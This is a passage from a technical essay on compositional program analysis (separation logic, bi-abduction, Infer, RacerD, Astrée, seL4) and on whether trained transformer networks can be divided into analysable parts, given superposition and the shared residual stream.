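provided that C assigns to no variable that R mentions. In an example from Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, the command `[x] = 2` turns x ↦ 0 into x ↦ 2, and by the frame rule it also turns y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 0 into y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 2. The rule needs its condition because the star separates memory cells but not variables. The command `x = 5` touches no memory cell at all, but if R is x ↦ 3, then R can be false afterwards, because `x` now holds a different address.

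Facts about memory that a function doesn't touch stay true after it runs. This holds because a triple in separation logic guarantees more than a Hoare triple does. If C starts in memory that satisfies P, it accesses only that memory and any new cells it allocates. P must therefore describe all the existing cells that C uses, which are called its footprint.

O'Hearn (2019), in a review article also titled *Separation Logic*, applies the frame rule to a function that deletes a binary tree. The contract is {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, where emp describes a piece of memory with no cells. The function calls itself on the left subtree, then the right, and then frees the root. For the first recursive call, R describes the root and the right subtree, so the rule guarantees that the call leaves both intact. For the second, R describes just the root. O'Hearn notes that without the rule, the proof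 would fail at these calls unless the contract also described what deletion leaves unchanged.

### Ownership as a type

*Separation and Information Hiding* (2009) offers another way to read a formula like x ↦ 3: *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009) treats it as a right to use the address `x` at that point in the program. The programming language Rust has a type system that tracks similar rights, so that programmers get some of the benefits of separation without writing any proofs. Every value in Rust has one owner at a time. The owner can lend the value out through references, either to any number of readers or to a single writer, but never to both at once. This function takes one reference of each kind:

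```
fn add_twice(total: &mut i32, step: &i32) {
    *total += *step;    // in Rust code, * follows a reference
    *total += *step;
}
```

`&mut` marks a reference used for writing, and `&` marks one used for reading. If `total` and `step` refer to separate cells that both contain 1, `total` ends up as 3. If they referred to the same cell, the result would be 4, because the first addition would also double the step. The equivalent C function allows both cases. Rust's compiler rejects the call `add_twice(&mut a, &a)`, so anyone checking the function's body can assume the cells are separate.

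As with ordinary types, the compiler checks each function using only the signatures of the functions it calls. The drawback is that it rejects some programs that would run safely, including the obvious way to write a list whose records point to both the next record and the previous one. Programmers can get around this with blocks marked `unsafe`, where they may use pointers that the compiler doesn't check.

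Tools for separation logic use similar distinctions. In *Compositional Symbolic Execution à la Carte (Extended Version)*, Ayoun, Lööw and colleagues (2026) built an analysis tool's model of memory from small blocks, including exclusive ownership, shared read-only ownership, and fractional ownership, in which several holders each have a share and writing requires all the shares. They proved that each block is sound and that their ways of combining blocks preserve soundness, so a new combination needs no new proof. Their model of JavaScript's memory took 302 lines of code, compared with 919 for the earlier version written in one piece.

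Interactions between blocks still take extra work. If a developer puts a model of main memory next to a model of a processor's registers, the result has no operation for moving a value from one to the other. The developer has to add such operations and prove them sound, but the existing proofs remain valid.

### Inferring the contract

Outside languages like Rust, somebody still has to write the contracts. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2009), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues presented a way to infer them. They worked on shape analysis, which determines what lists and other linked structures a program builds in memory. Until then, precise shape analyses had handled programs of up to about 10,000 lines. In the paper's extended 2011 version, Calcagno and colleagues add that they used to spend days or weeks studying a program and writing preconditions before they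 could run their earlier tool, SpaceInvader.

Abduction is the inference of a hypothesis that would explain something or fill a gap in an argument. Bi-abduction looks for two unknowns at once. At each call, the tool has a description A of the memory so far and the precondition B of the called function, and it solves

A * ?missing ⊢ B * ?frame

where ⊢ means that the left side guarantees the right. The missing part is memory that the function needs and A doesn't mention. The frame is memory in A that the function doesn't need.

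The following function sets a cell to 0 and returns its old content:

```
take(p) {
    q = new(0);      // a new cell containing 0
    swap(p, q);      // exchanges the contents of two cells
    old = [q];
    free(q);
    return old;
}
```

Suppose the tool already has the contract {x ↦ a * y ↦ b} swap(x, y) {x ↦ b * y ↦ a}. It starts `take` with emp, assuming nothing about memory, and proceeds as follows:

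1. After the first line, the memory is q ↦ 0.
2. The call to `swap` needs p ↦ a * q ↦ b. The tool solves q ↦ 0 * ?missing ⊢ p ↦ a * q ↦ b * ?frame. The missing part is p ↦ a, the frame is empty, and b is 0. The tool adds p ↦ a to the precondition of `take` and continues with p ↦ 0 * q ↦ a.
3. Reading `[q]` needs only the cell at `q`. Nothing is missing, the frame is p ↦ 0, and `old` becomes a.
4. Freeing `q` also needs only that cell. The frame is again p ↦ 0, and this is all that remains.

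The inferred contract is {p ↦ a} take(p) {p ↦ 0}, where a is the returned value. It omits `q`, which no caller can see. If a caller with memory s ↦ 7 * t ↦ 9 calls `take(s)`, the tool puts t ↦ 9 in the frame and derives s ↦ 0 * t ↦ 9 as the memory after the call.

The tool doesn't always choose the most general answer. If the memory is `x ↦ 3` and a function needs `y ↦ 3`, the tool infers that a second cell is missing, although the call would also be safe if `x` and `y` were the same address. The 2009 paper explains that considering every possible alias would create too many cases, and reports that ignoring them did little harm in the experiments.

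A loop that traverses a list needs one cell on its first pass, two by its second, and so on without end, so the tool has to guess a general precondition. After two cells, it guesses that the function needs a list of unspecified length. The guess is reasonable because few programs work on lists of two or three records and fail on four, but it can be wrong. The tool therefore analyses the function again from each guessed precondition and discards those that don't guarantee safety.

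### What the original tool achieved

Calcagno and colleagues tested their prototype, Abductor, on 13 small list programs, and it found safe preconditions for 12. The exception was a program that merges two sorted lists. This program may stop partway through one of them, depending on the numbers stored there, which Abductor doesn't track. All 30 preconditions Abductor guessed for it failed the second analysis.

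Abductor found contracts for all 121 functions in a Windows device driver of about 10,000 lines. One contract's precondition was so narrow that it excluded many of the function's paths and would not have fitted the code that calls the driver. SpaceInvader, which analysed the whole driver together with hand-written code representing its surroundings, had checked it more thoroughly.

The larger tests used one processor core and allowed one second per function. These are five of the 13 codebases:

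| Program | Lines of code | Functions | Functions with a contract | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 2.6.30 | 3,032,000 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 160 minutes |
| Gimp 2.4.6 | 705,000 | 16,087 | 53.6% | 140 minutes |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8g | 224,000 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 24 minutes |
| Bind 9.5.0 | 167,000 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 20 minutes |
| Apache 2.2.8 | 102,000 | 2,032 | 52.5% | 9 minutes |

No earlier precise shape analysis had handled code close to this size. Calcagno and colleagues attribute the scaling mainly to small contracts. A failure on one function didn't stop the tool from producing results for others. The tool never had to load a whole program into memory, and on Linux it ran four times as fast with eight cores as with one.

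Finding contracts for 60% of Linux functions doesn't show that those functions are free of pointer errors. A function counts as having a contract if Abductor found at least one precondition that some memory could satisfy, even if real callers don't always meet it. The analysis also ignored code running in parallel and assumed that unknown library functions had no side effects. Most of the contracts were simple. In the mail server Cyrus imapd, only 18 of 1,654 functions received preconditions that involved complex data structures. The analysis was fast partly because most functions access only a few memory cells and bi-abduction lets the tool ignore the rest.

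Abductor also reported 84 possible memory leaks in Cyrus imapd. On quick inspection, 19 were clearly real, 26 were false alarms, and the rest were hard to judge. Calcagno and colleagues had designed the tool to prove safety and were pleasantly surprised that it found bugs. According to *Compositional Symbolic Execution for the Next 700 Memory Models (Extended Version)* (2025), researchers later adapted bi-abduction to report only real bugs, and this version underlies Infer-Pulse, a successor to the original Infer analysis.

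### Sharing preconditions between branches

The original method infers a separate precondition for each path, and these preconditions can be unsafe when the path depends on something other than the function's arguments. Suppose a function reads a number that the user types, then copies data from address `a` if the number is 0 and from address `b` if it is 1. One path requires a valid cell at `a` and the other a valid cell at `b`. Neither precondition is safe alone, because the caller can't control what the user types. Abductor and Infer try to merge such preconditions, but *Compositional Shape Analysis with Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (Sextl, Rogalewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail on simple code. In one of the paper's examples, renaming a variable made Infer find a safe precondition that it had missed.

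In their method, all paths with the same starting point share one precondition. When the tool finds that one path needs the cell at `a`, it adds that cell to the shared precondition, so the function above requires both cells.

Sextl and colleagues also changed how loops are analysed. After one pass through a loop, their tool produces a candidate description of memory that should hold on every pass, then checks it by analysing the loop body again. The earlier tools fail on a loop that starts at the third record of a list, because they generalise the precondition to "a list with at least one record", which is too short to be safe. Because the new tool checks each candidate immediately, it doesn't need to analyse the whole function a second time. It usually analyses a loop twice, compared with at least four times for the older method.

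In experiments, the new method was faster than established tools and found usable contracts in more cases. The test programs were small, though some came from real libraries, and the method so far handles only lists and functions that don't call themselves.

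## How much of the success on large codebases is due to modularity?

In 2013, Facebook bought Monoidics, the start-up that had developed Infer from the research on bi-abduction. Facebook's engineers have since used compositional analysis on far more code than the three million lines of Linux that Abductor handled. In *Formal Reasoning*, O'Hearn concludes from this that automatic analysis can scale to large code if it works compositionally. But some tools that analyse whole programs at once also scale, and Facebook's tools had advantages besides modularity.

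### Infer, Zoncolan and RacerD

Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe how Facebook used Infer in 2015 in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*. Every night, Infer analysed the latest Android and iPhone code from scratch, which could take over four hours, and saved the summaries. When a programmer submitted a change for review, Infer reanalysed only the changed functions and those that depended on them. It had to comment within ten minutes on average to be useful to reviewers.

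*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Infer covered tens of millions of lines of code and that programmers had fixed over 100,000 of the problems it found. For null pointers, data races and security problems, more than half of the fixes in 2017 were for bugs that spanned several functions. A tool that analyzed each function without summaries of the others would have been even easier to scale, but would have missed these bugs.

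Zoncolan, another Facebook tool, looks for security holes in the company's website code, which is over 100 million lines long. It follows data that an attacker could control, such as text typed into a form, and warns if that data can reach a sensitive operation. It analyses all the code in less than 30 minutes on a 24-core server. It found 43.3% of the severe security bugs at Facebook, more than manual reviews or reports from outsiders did, and the company knew of about 11 that Zoncolan should have found but missed.

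The article attributes the speed to summaries and to analysing many functions in parallel, but adds that the summaries must be simple, with few or no lists of alternative cases. Otherwise they can grow too large, as they did on most of the Java programs that Zhang and colleagues tried.

RacerD, part of Infer, looks for data races in Java code. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) gives the cleanest measurement of how much time modularity saves, because it compares full and partial runs of the same analysis on the same app. Analysing Facebook's Android app from scratch took about 130 minutes on an unusually powerful machine. When RacerD analysed only what a code change required, more than half of the changes took under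 12 minutes on ordinary machines, including the time to build the code and run several other analysers.

On eight Java programs of 1,309 to 175,784 lines, RacerD was between 40 and 1,100 times as fast as Chord, a whole-program race detector from 2006. This comparison is less informative about modularity, because Chord is designed to find every race and needs a points-to analysis to do so. RacerD has no such analysis and looks for conflicts only between accesses that are written the same way in the code, so it can miss a race between accesses that use different names for the same memory cell. On the smallest program, a tool for downloading web pages, RacerD still found all six real bugs that Chord found. All nine of its warnings there were real, compared with six of Chord's 30.

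### The same warnings at a different time

Infer's developers first ran it once a night and assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none. When Infer instead posted its warnings as comments on new code changes, programmers fixed over 70% of them. The analysis and the rate of false alarms, which the developers put at under 20%, were the same in both cases.

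Programmers explained that a comment during review concerns code they are already thinking about. A warning on a list interrupts other work and may concern code that someone else wrote years ago. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two sets of warnings were about different code and the first set was small, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

The share of warnings that programmers fix can be lower than the share that are correct. Programmers fixed about half of RacerD's warnings before committing the change in question, and only 70% of those from another Facebook check, which in theory never gives a false alarm. Some programmers fix a problem in a later change, and some warnings concern code that belongs to another team. Blackshear and colleagues therefore estimate that only around 20% of RacerD's warnings were false alarms.

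Much of Infer's practical success came from showing people its results during code review. Modularity contributed to this indirectly, by letting Infer analyze a change without a full run, which could take more than an hour. By then the review might be over.

### What Infer has become

Infer's current engine is Pulse, which uses the later form of bi-abduction that is meant to report only real bugs. Facebook's 2026 release notes, *Infer version v1.3.0*, list the original bi-abduction analysis as removed and replaced by Pulse. Like the original analysis, Pulse computes a summary for each function. The abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform*, still describes Infer's approach as "modular, compositional".

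The largest published run of Pulse looked for loops and recursive calls that never end. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis of 23 open-source projects, with 50 million lines in total, on one 32-core server. The Linux kernel, at 26 million lines, took 10 minutes and 35 seconds. Pulse found more than 30 previously unknown bugs and gave 203 false alarms. Meta (formerly Facebook) also ran the check for endless recursion on code changes in a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. Within a few weeks, the check had stopped tens of faulty functions from entering the codebase, with almost no false alarms.

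MP4Box, a multimedia toolkit of 911,000 lines, took 45 minutes, about 120 times as long per line as Linux, with the same compositional method on the same machine. Dividing a program into functions limits how the work grows with the number of functions, but some functions take far more work to analyze than others.

The speed also depends on what the tool leaves out. By default, Pulse follows a loop for only three passes, on the assumption that most bugs show up early. Raising the limit to 20 increased the number of warnings on OpenSSL from 12 to 27, and the time from 86 to 157 seconds.

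For outside users, building the code may be a bigger obstacle than analysis time. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested Infer 1.3 on thousands of cases from a decade of C and C++ code. Infer failed on 119 of them. In 108 of these, the code failed to build, mostly because external components were missing. In the other 11, Infer ran out of time while still translating the code into its internal form.

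### Astrée and the Airbus

Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero and access beyond the end of an array. Unlike Infer, it is sound. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no such errors. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines took 80 minutes on a PC and gave no false alarms. Astrée later handled programs of up to a million lines.

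Astrée did this without function summaries. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues considered a modular analysis but decided against it because the programs had no useful boundaries (*Why does ASTRÉE scale up?*, 2009). Engineers draw the control system as a diagram, and a code generator turns it into C. The generator builds the program from copies of a few dozen small blocks, mostly under ten lines each, and scatters them through long stretches of code. The code is all inside one loop that runs at every clock tick and connects nearly all the variables. *ASTRÉE* (2003), a presentation of the tool, mentions more than 10,000 global variables and arrays and a loop of more than 75,000 lines. Summaries of the blocks would have had to describe complicated relations between variables, so Astrée inlines every function call.

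Inlining can produce a billion copies of a function, but these programs are unusually simple in other ways. They contain no recursion, no memory allocation while running and no parallel threads, and a block has at most two nested loops. Cousot and colleagues also tailored the analysis to them. For example, flight-control software contains many digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining its recent values, so Astrée has a component that computes the range of a filter's output. Four to five people worked for about seven years to develop the tool, and Cousot and colleagues expect it to give false alarms on other kinds of programs.

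Astrée also uses a kind of separation unrelated to functions. To prove that some operations are safe, it has to track relations such as x − y ≤ 5. Tracking them between all pairs of n variables takes time proportional to n³, or 10¹² steps for 10,000 variables. Astrée therefore groups variables that the program uses together into small packs and tracks relations only within each pack. If every pack had four variables and every variable belonged to three packs, there would be 7,500 packs, requiring 7,500 × 4³ = 480,000 steps in total.

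In the Airbus programs, pack size stayed constant as the code grew, and no variable belonged to more than three packs, so this part of the analysis took time proportional to the length of the code. Although everything in the program was connected, the relations that mattered for the proof each involved only a few variables. Nobody had marked the packs in the code. A simple rule found them, but it had to fit how the code generator worked.

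A whole-program analysis can also scale by being less precise, as Steensgaard's nearly linear points-to analysis does.

### Easy properties and accepted misses

The properties these tools check are weaker than full correctness. In 2015, Infer checked for null pointers and leaks of memory and other resources. It was weak on arithmetic and did not account for parallel threads. Even much simpler checks can be useful. Hajdu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Static Callgraph Reachability Analysis for WhatsApp Android App Health*, used Infer to find which functions can reach which others through calls. This kept almost a hundred new problems out of the app in three months.

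Tools also scale because their designers let them miss some of a program's possible behaviours. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, says its authors knew of no realistic whole-program tool that was fully sound. Tools usually cover most of a language soundly and ignore a few features that are hard to analyse. Examples are JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, and Java's reflection, which lets a program choose a function by a name it computes while running.

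A sound tool would have to assume that an unknown `eval` could do anything, including give any variable any value. The tool would then produce many false alarms and run more slowly, because it would have to track much larger sets of possibilities. Many tools therefore act as though `eval` did nothing unless they can work out in advance what text it will run. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". This practice is common among whole-program tools, so the success it brings has little to do with modularity.

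RacerD's developers originally set out to prove that programs contain no data races, and expected a first version to take about two years. Then the engineers of Facebook's Android app asked for help because they were about to convert single-threaded code to run on multiple threads. The developers gave up on proofs and instead built a tool that quickly found many likely races. They knew of only three races that it missed in the converted code, all caused by bugs in RacerD that they later fixed.

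### Code that suits the tool

Programmers change their code in ways that make it easier to analyse. Facebook developed its own programming language, Hack, partly so that tools could analyse the website's code better. When Zoncolan's developers reviewed old security bugs to decide what the tool should find, they left out most of the bugs because the language or a library now prevented them.

Converting the Android app also required changes that only helped the analysis and later readers. Programmers dealt with over 2,500 of RacerD's warnings in six months. In hundreds of cases, they added an annotation recording an assumption, such as that a function runs only on the main thread. These annotations gave RacerD the information it needed without changing how the code behaved. Engineers at WhatsApp also annotated the code for the reachability check.

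These records therefore come from code that people were adapting to the tools, so they are weaker evidence about code whose authors never see the tools' warnings.

### Callbacks and shared memory

A callback is a function that a program passes to another function, which then calls it. For example, a sorting function may take as an argument the function that compares two items. Callbacks cause the same difficulty for summaries as calls whose target depends on an argument's type. *Enhancing Infer Compositional Analysis with Summary Specialization* (Pichardie, 2025) describes a compromise in which Infer can use some assumptions about the callers to compute a summary, without having to analyse the whole program together.

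According to *Boosting Static Analysis with Dynamic Runtime Data at WhatsApp Server*, Infer sometimes fails to summarise a function because the code is too complex or calls an unknown library. It then explores no paths through that function, and the failure spreads to the function's callers, so Infer misses bugs in all of them. When Marescotti, Åhs and colleagues gave Infer data recorded while WhatsApp's code was running, it found more bugs in 76% of their runs.

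Shared memory is harder still, because one thread can change a value between any two steps of another. Two threads of 40 instructions each can interleave in about 10²³ ways. Blackshear and colleagues calculate that checking them at a billion per second would take 3.4 million years. RacerD never considers interleavings. For each method (a function that belongs to a class), its summary lists the memory accesses and what protects them. Here is a simplified version of their example, with four methods that use the same counter:

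| Method | Access | Only on the main thread? | Holds the lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Write | Yes | Yes |
| B | Read | Yes | No |
| C | Read | No | Yes |
| D | Write | No | Yes |

A and B can't run at the same time because both run only on the main thread. A and C can't either, because only one thread can hold the lock at a time. B and C can, but both only read. A, B and C are therefore safe together. Adding D creates a race with B, since D can write from another thread while B reads without the lock. RacerD finds this race by comparing the rows of the table. This approach works because programmers usually protect shared memory in ways simple enough to fit into a short summary.

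### Secure parts, insecure combination

Some properties can hold for every part of a system but fail for the whole. Noninterference, a security property, requires that people who see only a system's public outputs can learn nothing about its secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether noninterference still holds when secure systems are connected.

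A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose part A receives a secret bit s. A picks a random bit a, part B picks a random bit b, and they exchange these over private lines. A then publishes 1 if an odd number of s, a and b are 1, and 0 otherwise. B publishes 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A is secure on its own. Its published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever s is and whatever arrives from outside, because a is random and the public never sees it. B is secure for the same reason. But when A and B are connected, their published bits are equal if s is 0 and different if s is 1, so anyone who sees both bits learns the secret.

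A null-pointer error shows up in a single execution, whereas checking noninterference requires comparing what the public sees under different secrets. The guarantee for A depends on nobody learning anything about a, but it doesn't account for B's public output, which may also depend on a. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved if there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output can return to it as input, even indirectly. The example has feedback, because A sends a bit to B and B sends one back. They also gave a way of connecting parts that preserves the property even with feedback. Part-by-part reasoning about secrecy is therefore possible, but it isn't enough to check that each part has the property one wants of the whole.

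### Proving a kernel correct

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group proved that 7,500 of the lines of C behave exactly as a formal specification says. A computer checked the proof, but people wrote it by hand, and it is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of C.

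The whole project took about 25 person-years. NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation where the work was done, attributed 12 to proving the kernel correct and 10 to general tools and theories. It estimated that a second project of the same kind would take six person-years. The proof work found 160 bugs in the C code, compared with 16 found by testing. It also found about 300 in the design and specification.

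The kernel's developers could write a contract for each of its functions. But the functions share the data that records which program may use which memory, so a proof about one function must show that it preserves everything the others rely on. These contracts are long, and people had to work them out. The effort was due partly to the shared data and partly to the goal of full correctness, which is a far more demanding property than the absence of null pointers. O'Hearn writes that there is still no good way to get a little more assurance from such proofs for a little more effort.

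### Which part of the claim survives

Analysing a million lines doesn't require modularity at function boundaries, since Astrée did it without. Such modularity isn't sufficient either, given how long it took to verify a few thousand lines of seL4. The strongest case for it is code that thousands of people change every day. Infer runs on each change, and Calcagno and colleagues point out that Astrée would be hard to use this way because it analyses the whole program. RacerD's times for full runs and for single changes support this point.

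The fast analyses of large programs share a more general feature: for the property being checked, each piece of code depends on only a few facts about the rest. In ordinary software, function boundaries are a good guide to those facts, because programmers also need to understand one function at a time. Function boundaries were a poor guide in the Airbus code, so Cousot and colleagues had to find better groups themselves. Anyone who wants to analyse a trained network in parts is in a similar position, but has no code generator whose conventions they can look up.

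## What would count as a module in a trained network?

The grouping rule for the Airbus code worked because Astrée's developers knew what they wanted from a group of variables. Anyone looking for parts in a trained network needs a similar specification. Functions in well-written software have four properties that help an analyser, and each of them can serve as a test:

- Boundary: it is clear what belongs to the part and what doesn't. A compiler can tell exactly where `find` begins and ends.
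- Traffic: little passes between the part and the rest. `find` takes one integer and returns one pointer, so its summary can be short.
- Stability: one short description of the part holds in every context. Infer's summaries, for example, have to be right for every caller.
- Isolation: using the part leaves the rest undisturbed, which is what the frame rule guarantees for memory that a function doesn't touch.

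A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. The function `keep` in the earlier example has a clear boundary and little traffic, but it fails the isolation test because it adds 1 to a counter that `choose` reads. The null check could still ignore the counter because it covered both branches of `choose`. How much a failure matters depends on the property being checked.

### What the architecture settles

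Suppose a transformer's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical MLP layer has 16,384 neurons. These are the main candidates for parts:

| Part | Where its boundary comes from | What it can send to the rest at one token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Architecture | A vector that uses all 4,096 dimensions |
| Attention head | Architecture | A vector within 64 or 128 dimensions |
| Neuron | Architecture | One number |
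| Group of neurons | An analyst's choice | One number per neuron |
| Subspace | An analyst's choice | One number per dimension |
| Weight component | An optimisation procedure | Depends on the component |

A layer passes the boundary test, but nothing in its design limits the traffic. Its formula is the same for every input, but for an MLP layer of this size that formula contains about 134 million weights, so it isn't a short description. A head has much less traffic, and the output of an attention layer is the sum of what its heads produce. A neuron has even less, since it computes one number from a weighted sum of the whole stream and writes back a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The architecture doesn't determine whether anyone can say briefly what the number means.

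The neurons in a trained network have no predefined groups, so an analyst has to choose how to group them. Grouping them by the inputs they respond to may give different results from grouping them by their effects on the output. Researchers call a group of connected parts that does one job a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that deciding where one circuit ends and another begins is the central difficulty, though it can look like a detail.

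A subspace is a set of directions in the activations. It resembles a variable more than a function, because it stores information without computing anything. Its boundaries are also hard to identify, because rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 4,096 coordinates therefore have no special meaning, so analysts usually look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of directions at a time.

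Lee Sharkey explains in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders led some researchers to split up the weights instead. The procedure looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights a network's most natural global components because they describe how one unit directly affects another in every context. Weights are attractive for the stability test because they stay fixed, but one weight can still be part of several computations.

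None of these candidates is certain to have a short description that always holds. They also don't pass the isolation test by construction, because the parts that compute all write to the residual stream, and the subspaces lie within it.

### Reading and writing shared memory

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there, like a value in a global variable, for all later layers to read until one of them removes it. A layer can only add to the stream, so to erase a value it has to read the value and add its negative. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure in neurons whose output weights pointed nearly opposite to their input weights, and in attention heads that attended mainly to the current token and wrote back the negative of what they read. Someone with an accurate description of an early layer may therefore still know little about what later layers receive.

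Directions in the residual stream play the role that cell addresses play in ordinary memory. A layer reads a direction by taking its dot product with the stream, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Two directions at right angles behave like separate cells, so adding 5 along one doesn't change the reading of the other. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another.

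### Superposition

Superposition gets around this limit with directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

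Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of a single opposite pair, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to h recovers f₁, and applying it to −h recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are 1, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 10,000. The ReLU is essential because a readout without it leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

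High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because almost any two directions in them are nearly at right angles. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so in 4,096 dimensions the dot product typically has a size of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose a layer reads one feature while 64 others are active, all at strength 1. Each of the others shifts the reading by about 1/64, up or down at random. Because random shifts partly cancel, their typical total grows with the square root of their number, and here it is √64 × 1/64 = 0.125. The reading is therefore about 1 ± 0.125 if the feature is present and 0 ± 0.125 if it isn't.

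If the layer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present", it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations, about once in 30,000 readings. In a model that stores 100,000 features, about three absent ones would seem to be present. With 256 active features instead of 64, the noise would be 0.25, and that number would rise to more than 2,000.

Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random hardly reduces their average overlap. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on the typical overlap, which is 0.0153 for 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. But training can affect which features overlap, for example by reducing the overlap between features that often occur together.

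### How much isolation is left

Superposition weakens the isolation test because writing one feature slightly changes the readings of nearly all the others, while the frame rule allows no change. A nonlinear step such as a ReLU can remove many of these small changes. An analyst can reason about one feature at a time, with a margin of error, as long as few others are active and none is much stronger than the rest. For example, a single feature of strength 20 would shift a typical reading by 0.31.

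This is too weak for a sound analysis. If all 64 shifts went the same way, they would add up to 1, which is as large as the feature itself. That would almost never happen by chance, but someone searching for inputs that mislead the model might find one that causes it. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence from their toy models that superposition makes such attacks easier.

The calculation also assumes that later layers respond to each direction separately. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors fail both the stability test and the isolation test badly. However, Hewitt searched for vectors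 with this behaviour, so they show only that a direction needn't have one stable meaning. The directions a model normally uses might still have one.

Two features can also appear strongly connected in the weights merely because the direction one is written along overlaps with the direction the other is computed from. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they joined were never active together. The weights alone therefore overstate how much features interact, much as an imprecise points-to list makes a program look more connected than it is.

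### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network of this kind to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network shared its neurons among many features and still computed useful approximations.

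Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features, meaning whether both are present. Their construction works roughly like this:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features.
2. Have each neuron add up its connected features, subtract 1, and replace a negative result with 0. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its features are present.
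3. To find out whether A and B are both present, average the neurons connected to both.

Other features sometimes activate the same neurons, but if few features are present at once, this has little effect on the average. For m features, the construction needs about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, while m^(2/3) is 100.

The ignored factors can be enormous, though. For a related construction, Shi and colleagues calculate that the formula gives about 25 billion neurons for a million features.

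Noise would build up if a network repeated such steps over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the errors. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, the circuit's width is about 262,000.

Sharing also has limits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing n features takes at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters, while storing them can take as few as log n neurons. For a million features, √(n log n) is about 4,500 and log n is about 20, before constant factors. The limit applies to designs that must handle any task in the class, such as any chosen list of ANDs, and a single fixed task may need less. Even so, the result suggests that a network can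 store far more features than it can compute, and that its parameter count is a better guide to the number of computations than the number of available directions is.

These results show what weights could do, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that they don't show what models actually learn. Shi and colleagues review experiments on what models learn. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it seemed to do better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that the usual training objective, squared error, led the network to handle half the features and ignore the rest. With an objective that penalised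 large errors more heavily, the network did share its neurons, using five to seven for each feature.

Large language models may not compute this way either. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not among the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

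### Three claims about tangled networks

Three claims about a network can each be true without the others, though people often treat them as one: that its neurons aren't specialised, that its features overlap, and that its computations can't be separated.

If one feature raises two neurons equally and another raises the first neuron while lowering the second by the same amount, both neurons respond to both features. But the features' directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

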